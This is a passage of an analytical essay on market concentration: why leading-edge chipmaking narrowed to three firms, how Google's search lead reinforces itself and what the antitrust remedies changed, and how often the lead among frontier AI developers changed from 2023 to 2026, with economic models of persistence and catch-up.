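| 5 nm | 2020 | 3, possibly also SMIC | None | $9.6bn |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 3 | | $12bn |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 3 | | $16bn |

WikiChip's counts include firms that reached a node long after the leaders. Two of its 27 firms at 130 nm, HLMC and SkyWater, were founded in 2010 and 2017. Without them the count is 25, the number Thompson and Spanuth give for 2002–03. At 14 nm, leaving out the latecomers SMIC and UMC gives four firms (Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries), which matches Thompson and Spanuth's count for 2014–16 and SemiWiki's *The 2016 leading edge semiconductor landscape*. WikiChip also lists GlobalFoundries at 7 nm, but the company cancelled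 that node in 2018. A few of the departures were really mergers, since Hitachi and Mitsubishi had combined their chip businesses in Renesas.

The projected costs look about right. ICLE's *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a paper from a think tank generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, puts the cost of a leading-edge fab in the low billions of dollars in the early 2000s and at $10–20 billion or more today. At growth of 11 per cent a year, the cost doubles every six to seven years, rather than every four as chipmakers often say.

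### How TSMC came to lead

For decades most chip companies designed and made their own chips. That worked while one company could sell enough chips to pay for a fab. TSMC, founded in 1987, made chips only for other companies, a business called a *foundry*. By pooling orders from many customers, it could keep expensive machines busy, spread the cost of research and learn faster by making more chips.

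Foundries also made it much easier for firms to stop developing leading-edge processes. Texas Instruments stopped developing its own advanced digital processes after 45 nm and bought from foundries instead. AMD split off its factories in 2009 as GlobalFoundries, and in 2015 IBM paid GlobalFoundries to take over its chip factories. The weaker chipmakers did try to join forces. IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries shared development work for years, and GlobalFoundries stayed at the leading edge for one more node by licensing Samsung's 14 nm process.

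When GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nm, AMD was already making many of its most advanced chips at TSMC, according to Communications of the ACM. When a company left, the remaining makers thus tended to get more orders. EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* compares what foundries earned per wafer (the silicon disc from which they cut chips) in 2014 and 2019. TSMC, by then the only pure foundry at 7 nm, earned 13 per cent more per wafer, while GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC earned 2, 14 and 19 per cent less. TSMC's gains were cumulative because it could put the extra revenue into the next node, and it made them without taking over anyone's factories.

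Intel had the best manufacturing in the world until the mid-2010s and sold enough processors to fill its own fabs. Then its 10 nm process ran years late, while TSMC kept to its schedule and moved early to a new way of printing chips. A leader with ample money can evidently still lose its place through bad engineering, so costs alone don't fully predict which chipmakers stay ahead.

The new method was extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto the wafer. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm in the best older machines, so it can print much finer lines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and its newest model costs over $400 million. Nikon and Canon, which once led in lithography, never brought an EUV machine to market. In 2012 ASML's largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, all bought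 shares in the company and helped pay for its research, choosing to finance one supplier that might succeed rather than keep two going.

### Sutton's theory of sunk costs

*Sunk costs and market structure* (Sutton, 1991) explains why some markets have room for only a few firms. A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover if it leaves, such as the cost of developing a new process. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) sets out the simplest version of Sutton's model, in which customers spend a total of S on identical products and each firm must pay a sunk cost F to enter.

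If N equal firms each choose how much to produce, a standard result is that each keeps a margin of 1/N of its sales. Each firm sells S/N, so it earns S/N² before paying F. New firms enter until that profit only just covers F, which gives

N = √(S/F).

Suppose S = 100F. Ten firms each sell 10F and keep a tenth of it, which just covers F. If an eleventh enters, each firm sells about 9.1F and keeps an eleventh of that, or 0.83F, so they all lose money. The market would have to quadruple to 400F to support twenty firms, because each additional firm lowers every firm's margin as well as its share.

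This formula explains only part of the decline in the number of leading-edge chipmakers. Thompson and Spanuth report that fixed costs, including process development, grew by about 13 per cent a year while the semiconductor market grew by 5 per cent, so S/F shrank by about 7 per cent a year. Starting from 25 firms in 2002–03, the formula gives about 16 by 2015, but there were four.

Sutton's other case, in which firms can spend more to make a better product and customers will pay for the improvement, fits chipmaking better. A larger market makes it more worthwhile to outspend rivals, so F rises along with S. If a firm has to spend a ninth of the market's sales to stay competitive, the formula gives three firms whether the market is worth $90 billion or $900 billion. Ford and Stern show that beyond a certain size, the number of firms can fall as the market grows, although customers may still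 gain because quality improves faster than prices rise.

TSMC's accounts appear to fit this case. According to ICLE, its capital spending has stayed at roughly 30–50 per cent of revenue since 2009, so it has grown along with sales. Chip designers expect a better process every few years, and a manufacturer that fails to deliver one can lose their business for years. However, the review *Sunk cost and market structure* points out that actual concentration can be higher than Sutton's lower bound. The theory can explain why there are few leading-edge chipmakers, but not why there are exactly three or why TSMC is the largest.

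Balancing gave the smaller chipmakers little protection. States such as Wei and Macedon could look for allies against an invader, but Panasonic faced no invader, and an alliance with Fujitsu would have helped only if the two companies together had enough orders to fill a fab.

### Why the number has not fallen further

Thompson and Spanuth calculated that if costs and sales kept growing at the same rates, the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer sometime between 2026 and 2032. They offered this as proof that the trends could not continue, and expected manufacturers to slow down instead. In 2026, Intel, Samsung and TSMC were all increasing production of 2 nm-class chips, as Lapedus reports in *Foundryecosystem Report*, and the AI boom had left leading-edge capacity in short supply.

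One reason is that customers want a second source. A company that can buy from only one manufacturer has little bargaining power and no fallback if an earthquake or a war halts production. Epoch AI notes that TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. An analyst quoted in Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC* says Amazon, Microsoft and Google have struggled to get enough TSMC capacity for their own processors. Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel in 2025, although it had sold a quarter of its stake by the end of September 2026.

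But the first buyers to support a second supplier take a risk. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* warns that one maker's logic chips cannot directly replace another's in a shortage, because customers must adapt their designs to each process. Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) quotes an executive who feared that a company leaving TSMC for Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer, could not return if the move failed. Each buyer would like TSMC to have a strong competitor but would prefer that other buyers take the risk, which is the same collective-action problem that states face when confronting a potential hegemon.

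Intel's results show how slowly such support arrives. Intel (2026) reported foundry revenue of $6.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026 but subtracted $6.3 billion for sales between its own divisions, so it was still making chips almost entirely for itself. The foundry lost $1.9 billion that quarter (Hsiao, 2026). In November Intel announced the first outside customer for 18A, its most advanced process, but did not name the customer. *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (ABC Money, 2026) adds that the deal covers a variant still in early, low-volume production. It also notes that reports in 2025 had linked Microsoft to the process, so the customer may not be new. Intel's chief executive put the share of usable chips at about 70 per cent.

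Samsung makes leading-edge chips for other companies. It began producing 2 nm chips in 2025, and its memory and phone businesses can help support its foundry through bad years. But it is still a distant second in the foundry market. The Machine Behind AI, an unsigned online guide, puts its share at about 7 per cent and describes trouble getting enough usable chips from its 3 nm process. Three manufacturers are at the leading edge, but customers needing large volumes have had at most two to choose from.

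### Governments as backers

Governments have their own reasons to prevent dependence on one company in Taiwan. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take a 9.9 per cent stake in Intel. According to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026), it paid with $8.9 billion in grants that it had awarded but not yet handed over. This resembles a state subsidising a weaker ally so that it can keep fighting. But American subsidies cannot explain why three firms were left in 2020, because the programme dates from 2022. Until then Intel had funded its chipmaking from processor sales, and Samsung from its other businesses.

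Japan has tried to create a new competitor. Rapidus, founded in 2022, has $15 billion in state backing and plans to make 2 nm chips on the island of Hokkaido. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that the company had no committed high-volume customer in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that it had also missed its summer target for working memory cells, a basic test of any new process. In December, Rapidus postponed production of some chips to the year ending March 2029 or later, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. It still plans to produce others a year earlier. So far, it has built a fab and made prototypes but has not started commercial production.

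Export controls also help a weaker producer by giving it customers who cannot buy elsewhere. The Netherlands does not let ASML sell EUV machines to China, and American rules restrict which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy abroad, so many of these companies have to turn to SMIC, China's leading foundry. In Sutton's simple model, dividing a market of 100F into two closed halves leaves room for seven firms in each, or fourteen instead of ten. The division also raises total costs, because each half pays for its own factories and research.

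The same controls keep SMIC behind. Without EUV, it has to print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, which takes longer and creates more defects. Good public evidence on its progress is scarce. The unsigned analyses closelooknet (2026) and cosmogenic both place it at 7 nm, while WikiChip also lists it at 5 nm. The Chinese government has spent tens of billions of dollars on the industry, but IAPS's *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China* concludes that corruption and waste consumed some of it and that the leading companies probably couldn't make effective use of much more money. According to cosmogenic, China aims to have its own EUV machine between 2028 and 2030. If it succeeds, ASML will have its first competitor in EUV, and SMIC could attempt the nodes it has had to skip.

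## Web search and the question of how long market leaders last

Rising fixed costs cut the number of leading-edge chipmakers to three. American web search has been even more concentrated, for a different reason. Google handled about 80 per cent of queries in 2009 and nearly 90 per cent in 2020, and a federal court has concluded that its lead was partly self-reinforcing. But a firm can also stay ahead for decades because it is better than its rivals or had early luck. A long-lasting lead is therefore weak evidence of a self-reinforcing advantage unless we have some idea how long leaders would last without one.

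### How Google's lead feeds itself

The US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search (search engines that cover the whole web). According to his *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), Google received 89.2 per cent of American queries in 2020, and 94.9 per cent of those on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing came second with 5.5 per cent overall.

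Google's lead reinforces itself in a loop with three steps. First, queries improve results. A search engine learns from which results people click and which they ignore, and having more of this data helps most with rare queries. If Americans type a phrase 100,000 times a month, Google gets about 89,000 of those queries and Bing about 5,500, so both can learn what people want. If they type it 20 times, Google gets about 18 and Bing gets one.

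The second link is that more users bring in more advertising revenue, and Google spent some of that revenue on being the default search engine in browsers and on phones. In 2021 it paid companies such as Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and Verizon more than $26 billion for this.

Finally, being the default brings a search engine more queries, because many people never change the setting. About half of American queries came through the defaults that these contracts covered. Mehta drew a comparison with Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default and has 80 per cent of searches (SiliconANGLE, 2024). That figure probably exaggerates the power of defaults, since people who strongly prefer Google often install its Chrome browser instead, leaving Edge with users who don't mind Bing.

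Mehta accepted that Google was widely recognised as the best search engine in the country. It is hard to say how much of Google's lead this explains, because some of that quality comes from the queries its users enter. But Microsoft had ample money and had run Bing since 2009 without gaining much market share. Mehta found no sign of "fluid market shares, lost business, or new entrants".

### What the court changed, and what happened next

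Mehta's orders in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) affect all three links:

| Link | What he ordered | What he refused |
|---|---|---|
| Queries improve results | Google must share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, and supply them with search results and ads | Sharing of advertising data |
| Revenue buys placement | Google may not sign exclusive contracts, or pay partners on condition that they keep its products in place for more than a year | A ban on paying for placement |
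| Placement brings queries | Google may not stop partners from also distributing rival search engines, browsers or AI products | A forced sale of Chrome, and screens that ask users to choose a search engine |

Mehta allowed Google's payments to distributors to continue because ending them would harm the distributors, in some cases severely. This leaves the second link largely intact. Sharma (2025), in *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay*, points out that Mehta himself expected distributors to keep choosing Google. The states made the same complaint on appeal, arguing that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

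The final judgment of December 2025 runs for six years, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. Google has appealed the 2024 ruling. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argues in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). It says that device makers were always free to promote Bing as well. If Google wins, the order to share data will lapse, according to Mediafax's *Google contestă hotărârea unei instanțe din SUA privind monopolul în domeniul căutărilor*. The appeals court will hear the case in January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026).

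By the 2025 decision, no existing rival had taken market share from Google, and no new search engine had entered the market. But tens of millions of people were using chatbots such as ChatGPT to find information they had once looked for with search engines. No witness at the original trial had described these products as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Mehta thought chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines, but he extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's own AI products so that its dominance in search would not carry over to AI.

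A chatbot can take queries from Google without being a better search engine, so its maker can avoid part of the loop. It still needs up-to-date information from the web, which Google is unusually well placed to supply. Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, reports that in November 2026 the committee of experts overseeing the data-sharing order told the court that Google could supply search results to AI companies while blocking "grounding", the use of those results as a basis for a model's answers. An AI company could then presumably show Google's results but not build its answers on them. Koenig (2026), in *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*, reports that several rivals and academics think the remedies are too weak to stop Google from dominating both search and AI.

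### When leaders pull ahead and when laggards catch up

*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (1993), by Christopher Budd, Christopher Harris and John Vickers, examines in general terms when one firm's lead over another grows. In its model, two firms keep spending money to get ahead of each other, while luck also moves the gap between them. The main result is that the gap tends to move towards whichever position gives the firms the larger combined profit.

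Suppose two firms earn 40 each when they are level, and one of them is now a step ahead. The next step will either bring them level again or put the leader two steps ahead, where it would earn 90 and the laggard 10. The leader has 90 − 40 = 50 at stake, and the laggard has 40 − 10 = 30. The leader will therefore usually spend more, and the lead will tend to grow. The gap between the two stakes, 20, equals the gap in combined profit between the lopsided market (100) and the level one (80). Combined profit is often higher in lopsided markets because the firms compete less fiercely on price.

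The result reverses if the leader has little left to gain. Suppose it would earn only 60 from being two steps ahead, because few customers are left to win, while the laggard would still earn 10. Combined profit in the lopsided market is now 70. The leader has 20 at stake and the laggard still has 30, so the laggard tries harder and tends to catch up.

The same reasoning applies to bidding for default placement. If losing the default on a phone would cost Google more than Microsoft would gain from winning it, Google will outbid Microsoft, however rich Microsoft is. Shorter contracts give the rival more chances to bid but do not change which company is willing to pay more.

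In *Investment and Market Dominance* (2001), Susan Athey and Armin Schmutzler study how much each improvement is worth to a firm, using a model that allows for more than two firms. An improvement is often worth more to a bigger firm because it applies to more sales. With the 2020 shares, a change that earned one extra cent per query would have been worth about sixteen times as much to Google as to Bing. A laggard also invests less if it expects the leader to keep investing, because its own investment then looks less rewarding.

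This advantage disappears if improvement is much harder for the leader, which may have to invent each new feature while a laggard can copy it. In the one-cent example, Google would still get the better return unless the change cost it more than sixteen times what it cost Microsoft. The two families of models differ on whether the next improvement, after its cost, is worth more to the leader or to the laggard. Large markets that reward scale favour the leader, while a laggard benefits when copying is cheap.

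### Concentration by luck alone

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's chance of growing by any given percentage does not depend on its size. Under this rule, which economists call Gibrat's law, an industry that starts with firms of equal size becomes concentrated even though large firms have no advantage in how fast they grow.

Suppose eight firms start with sales of 100 each, and in every round each firm is equally likely to double or halve. If luck divides the firms of each size exactly in half, as far as it can, the industry develops like this:

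| Round | Sales | Largest firm's share |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Eight firms at 100 | 12.5% |
| 1 | Four at 200, four at 50 | 20% |
| 2 | Two at 400, four at 100, two at 25 | 32% |
| 3 | One at 800, three at 200, three at 50, one at 12.5 | 51% |

After three rounds one firm has more than half the market. It never had better prospects than the others, and it is as likely as they are to halve in the next round. The market becomes concentrated because percentage changes compound. A firm that doubles three times grows by 700 per cent, while a firm that halves three times shrinks by only 87.5 per cent. If sales typically move by about 20 per cent a year, three rounds of doubling or halving take around 36 years. With enough rounds and no new entrants, one firm will end up with nearly the whole market.

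Luck can also keep a leader in front for a long time. If two people toss a fair coin once a day for a year and count their wins, there is an even chance that whoever is ahead halfway through will stay ahead until the end. Most people would expect the lead to change more often. The mathematician William Feller thought this was the most surprising result in the study of random processes.

### Sutton's study of Japanese industries

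Economists had long argued about whether market leaders last. One side followed the business historian Alfred Chandler, who thought leading firms had superior capabilities and kept their position for a long time. The other followed Joseph Schumpeter, who thought innovators soon displaced them. According to *The persistence of market leadership* (Kato and Honjo, 2009), leaders in Japanese manufacturing from 1975 to 2004 kept their position for 20 years on average. Either side could claim that figure as support, because neither had said how many years counted as a long time.

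John Sutton, whose theory of sunk costs helps to explain the small number of chipmakers, compared how long market leaders last with what luck alone would produce. *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate* (Sutton, 2004) followed the market shares of the leading firms in 45 narrowly defined Japanese industries, including beer, margarine and cash registers, for at least 23 years from the mid-1970s. Sutton chose Japan partly because mergers were rare there, and only one involved leading firms in these industries. Frequent mergers would have made it hard to tell whether a firm had lost its lead or changed owners.

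His benchmark is a market in which the gap between the top two firms moves at random. If the gap narrows one year, it is no more likely to narrow again the next year than to widen. Leaders should last longer than in this benchmark if they respond to a threat by trying harder, and lose their position sooner if they coast.

The data did not follow Gibrat's law exactly. Under that law, a firm with 40 per cent of the market should see the same percentage swings in its share as a firm with 10 per cent. Sutton found that the larger firm's percentage swings were about half as large. A likely reason is that a large firm sells many products, and good luck with some offsets bad luck with others. Large leaders are therefore steadier than Gibrat's law implies, even without any advantage in growth.

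Sutton's first test uses the coin-tossing result. Once the second firm has overtaken the first, he divides the remaining years in half. If only luck is at work, the chance of another overtaking in the second half is one in two, however volatile the industry is. Eighteen industries had enough years left for the test, so we would expect nine to have an overtaking in the second half, but only five did. Luck would produce five or fewer about 5 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive but far from conclusive.

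For the second test he simulated all 45 industries, drawing random changes from each industry's own record, and counted how often the second firm overtook the leader. These are the results when the count starts in the fifth year of the data:

| Years elapsed | Actual overtakings | Average if only luck is at work | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.2–6.0 |
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7–11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 7.1–16.4 |
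| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 9.4–18.9 |

After 15 years, the original runner-up had not overtaken the leader in 34 of the 45 industries. Luck alone would have produced about 30 such cases, so most of this persistence needs no special explanation. Sutton repeated the exercise from four starting dates, and for two of them the number of overtakings fell outside the range expected from luck. The published version, *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (Sutton, 2007), concludes that at least some industries show a bias towards longer leadership.

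Sutton doubts that one mechanism explains this bias. Margarine makers introduced scores of new varieties, but their shares barely moved because rivals quickly copied whatever sold well. Cash register technology also changed fast, but shares in that industry swung wildly as one firm after another gained a technical advantage. In beer, years of competition over new bottles and cans changed little. Then in the 1980s Asahi, the fourth-largest brewer, rose to second place after introducing a dry beer that its rivals were slow to imitate. Sutton thinks the rivals had misjudged how well the new beer would do, and no outside economist could have measured that in advance. His examples fit the idea that copying decides whether a lead grows, but they show how hard it is to predict when rivals will copy.

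Kato and Honjo found that leadership lasted longer in industries that needed a lot of capital and in those with legal cartels. It ended sooner where demand was volatile, research spending was high or imports were a large share of sales. Web search requires heavy spending on both capital and research, so these averages don't clearly indicate whether Google's lead should be longer or shorter than usual.

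Sutton's data also contain few markets like search. The top two firms were so dominant that one firm's gain was clearly the other's loss in only four of the 45 industries. No leader lost its place in those four, but the gaps were so wide and the shares so steady that chance alone would have produced almost no changes of leader. The same would probably be true of a search engine with 89 per cent of the market and a rival with 5.5 per cent. Google's long dominance is therefore weak evidence on whether its lead reinforces itself. Evidence on the individual links in that feedback loop, such as how much Google was willing to pay to be the default search engine, is more useful.

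### Courts above the firms

Google's smaller rivals could never have outbid it to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, even together. Instead, a court ordered Google to give them data. States under anarchy have no such court. Having a court also eases the collective-action problem for rivals, since the public pays for enforcement and none of them has to risk much by going first. The small German states similarly invoked the laws of the Holy Roman Empire, though an American court has far more power to enforce its orders than the Empire had.

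Under the Sherman Act of 1890, an American firm may win a monopoly by making a better product but may not gain or keep one by shutting out rivals. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that divided Standard Oil into 34 companies. In 1982 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, agreed to give up its local networks, and in 1984 seven regional companies took them over. Regulators then approved mergers that reduced the seven to three by the end of 2006. A break-up keeps an industry divided among several firms only if regulators continue to protect that division.

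More recent cases have ended in milder remedies. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but the next year an appeals court overturned that order while upholding much of the case. Microsoft then accepted limits on its contracts. An article from the California Lawyers Association describes Mehta's rulings as heavily influenced by the Microsoft decisions. He too restricted contracts, without breaking up Google. He wrote that courts should approach such remedies with humility, because they require a judge to predict the future of an industry in which he has no expertise.

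Courts are also slow. More than six years will have passed between the suit against Google and the hearing of its appeal, and chatbots became widespread in the meantime. In the same year that Google was sued, the Federal Trade Commission sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The trial judge ruled for Meta in November 2025, because by then Meta was competing with TikTok and YouTube and the agency had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly.

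## AI developers, 2023 to 2026: frequent changes of leader

The lead in AI models has changed far more often than the lead in American web search, which Google has held for well over a decade. Since March 2023, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had the leading model, and none has led for a full year without interruption.

### Who has led, and for how long

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had led it by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI found that none of them had led for much more than three months.

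That count is of models, and companies often replace their own. In a later edition of the scores from Epoch AI, eight of the 17 changes put one OpenAI model in place of another. Grouping the models by company gives longer leads:

| Company in front | From | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
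| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | March 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | 86 | Claude Fable 5 |

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the same index, about 4.5 points above Fable 5, which put OpenAI back in the lead. By then OpenAI had led for about four-fifths of the time since GPT-4, and whenever it lost the lead it regained it within three months. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. OpenAI, which sells the model,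 produced these figures itself and chose which tests to publicise.

Many of the leads were also small. Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the earlier edition of the index and 0.8 points ahead in the later one. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so these differences are too small to show which model was better.

The order of releases can change the leader even when no company is really overtaking another. Suppose three companies all improve at 14 points a year and take turns releasing models, each company once every four months. A new model appears about every 40 days and beats the previous one by about 1.6 points, so the lead changes nine times a year among companies that are exactly level. These changes are therefore not comparable with the overtakings that Sutton counted in Japanese industries using annual market shares.

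The number of companies close behind the leader is better evidence that developers are closely matched. In early August 2026, eight developers had a model within nine points of the top score: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. At the recent rate of progress, a nine-point gain takes less than eight months.

### How far behind the open models are

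Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. The lag between the best closed models and the best of these open-weight models shows how soon a leader's abilities become available to everybody. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months, or about 7 index points. For the months after January 2026, its estimate was four months and 8 points. The gap may have widened slightly, but a one-month difference between two averages of noisy scores is weak evidence of a trend.

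The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an October 2026 estimate that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The leading open model in this field was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Despite the lag, Epoch's researchers used it to turn published but not yet distributed security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

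scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that such figures usually look backwards. They give the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model released in July 2026, scored 157.3, a level that OpenAI had passed 19 weeks earlier. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower needs to reach today's frontier. Kimi K3 was about 5 points behind Fable 5, so at 14 points a year Moonshot would need a little over four months to make up the difference, and at 10 points a year more than six. If the leader speeds up and the follower does not, the backward-looking gap can remain short for a while even though catching up has become much harder.

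Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this estimate with a model Moonshot released ten weeks later, which rivalled the American leaders on key tests. But Epoch's later estimate of the lag for open models in cyber falls within Amodei's range, so success on the well-known tests did not mean that Chinese developers had caught up in cyber.

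In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a gap that repeatedly widens when one developer jumps ahead and narrows when others reproduce the advance. They also think the followers' models have become more useful. By their account, almost nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that alarmed investors in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

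### Why followers catch up

The simplest way for a developer to catch up is to copy its rivals' methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several rivals had their own within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI had used for o1, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Once one company has shown that an approach works, others can pursue it without paying for the failed alternatives. Published research and gossip also help them.

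Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. By July 2026 the company had released a model that scored 150, the level OpenAI had reached eleven months earlier. But researchers move to the leading companies too. According to Epoch's essay, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

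The channel that helps followers most is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. DeepSeek demonstrated the method by training smaller models on R1's outputs. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 72 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 34 per cent. Distillation transfers a good deal of ability, but less to very small models. A follower's scores on the tests it trained for may also overstate its general ability. Epoch guesses in its essay that distillation reduces the computation a follower needs several-fold, which would not make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

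Leaders can restrict rivals' use of their models. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure that it limits how much Claude helps with requests aimed at building frontier models. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation with GPT-6.2. Either company could also keep its best model to itself or offer it only to a few trusted customers, as Anthropic did for a time with its Mythos models.

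Followers have two other advantages that the Warring States lacked. Those outside China can mostly buy the same chips as the leader, from the same few suppliers. And investors have been willing to cover their losses, which come largely from the cost of research. With ample capital, a developer can operate longer before it must recover its sunk costs or leave the market, so there may now be more developers than their revenues could support.

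These conditions depend on the rivals being companies run by people under law. An engineer can resign and join a competitor. A developer that falls behind may lose customers, but it needn't fear that the leader will seize its data centres. Several developers have also remained in competition without any coalition against OpenAI, so their rivalry is poor evidence that balancing works. None of this shows how AI systems pursuing their own goals would treat one another.

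### What favours concentration

The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition among less capable models. Their *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) describes fierce competition among the leading developers too, but identifies economies of scale and scope that could still concentrate the market.

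An AI developer that sells more answers has a lower average cost per answer, because it spreads the expense of training over more sales. Suppose training a model costs $2 billion and each answer then costs a tenth of a cent. A company that sells a trillion answers has a total cost of 0.3 cents per answer, while one that sells 100 billion has a cost of 2.1 cents. The larger company could therefore make a profit at prices that would cause the smaller one to lose money.

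So far this advantage has been hard to keep, because models become outdated so quickly. The leader has to pay for training again within months, and cheaper models take part of its market in the meantime. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that these cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Competition also affects the prices of the most advanced models. OpenAI charged 20 per cent less for input and output text with GPT-6.2 Astra than it had with GPT-6 Astra two months earlier.

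But a market whose leader changes often can still become concentrated if each new attempt costs more than the last, as happened in chipmaking. AI developers have a loop like Google's in search, in which better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for computing capacity, and capacity helps produce better models. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. In 2025 it spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Developers use most of their computing for experiments rather than the final training run, so a company that copies a finished method still has to do much of the work of making it succeed. By the time its own training run ends, perhaps three months later, the leader has made further progress.

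Epoch's essay concludes that computing capacity is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. It counts Google among the companies rich in computing power, yet in early August 2026 Google's best model on the index scored below those of Moonshot and Alibaba. Capacity may be necessary for a lead but not enough to secure one, much as Intel's money was not enough to fix its 10 nm process.

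Acquisitions can concentrate the industry without changing the top of the rankings. In September 2026 Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the site where most developers share open models, for $12.93 billion. Vipra and Korinek worry about this kind of vertical integration because a company that controls something its rivals depend on can favour its own products. The Next Web reported that Nvidia had promised to leave the site open, which would reduce this danger for only as long as Nvidia kept its promise.

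### What the rankings miss

Public rankings mostly cover released models. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, selected partners were already using it to find security flaws, before any public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. OpenAI ranked first in the index from April until early June, but Epoch's data listed an early version of Mythos Preview without a score. A company could therefore have led in an important field for months without appearing at the top of the ranking.

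The index also compares single models, although a developer with ten times the computing capacity of a rival can run far more copies of an equally good one. This hardly affects a customer who wants one contract checked, but it could matter a great deal to a company that uses its models to do research, since more copies could run more experiments at once.

### AI systems doing AI research

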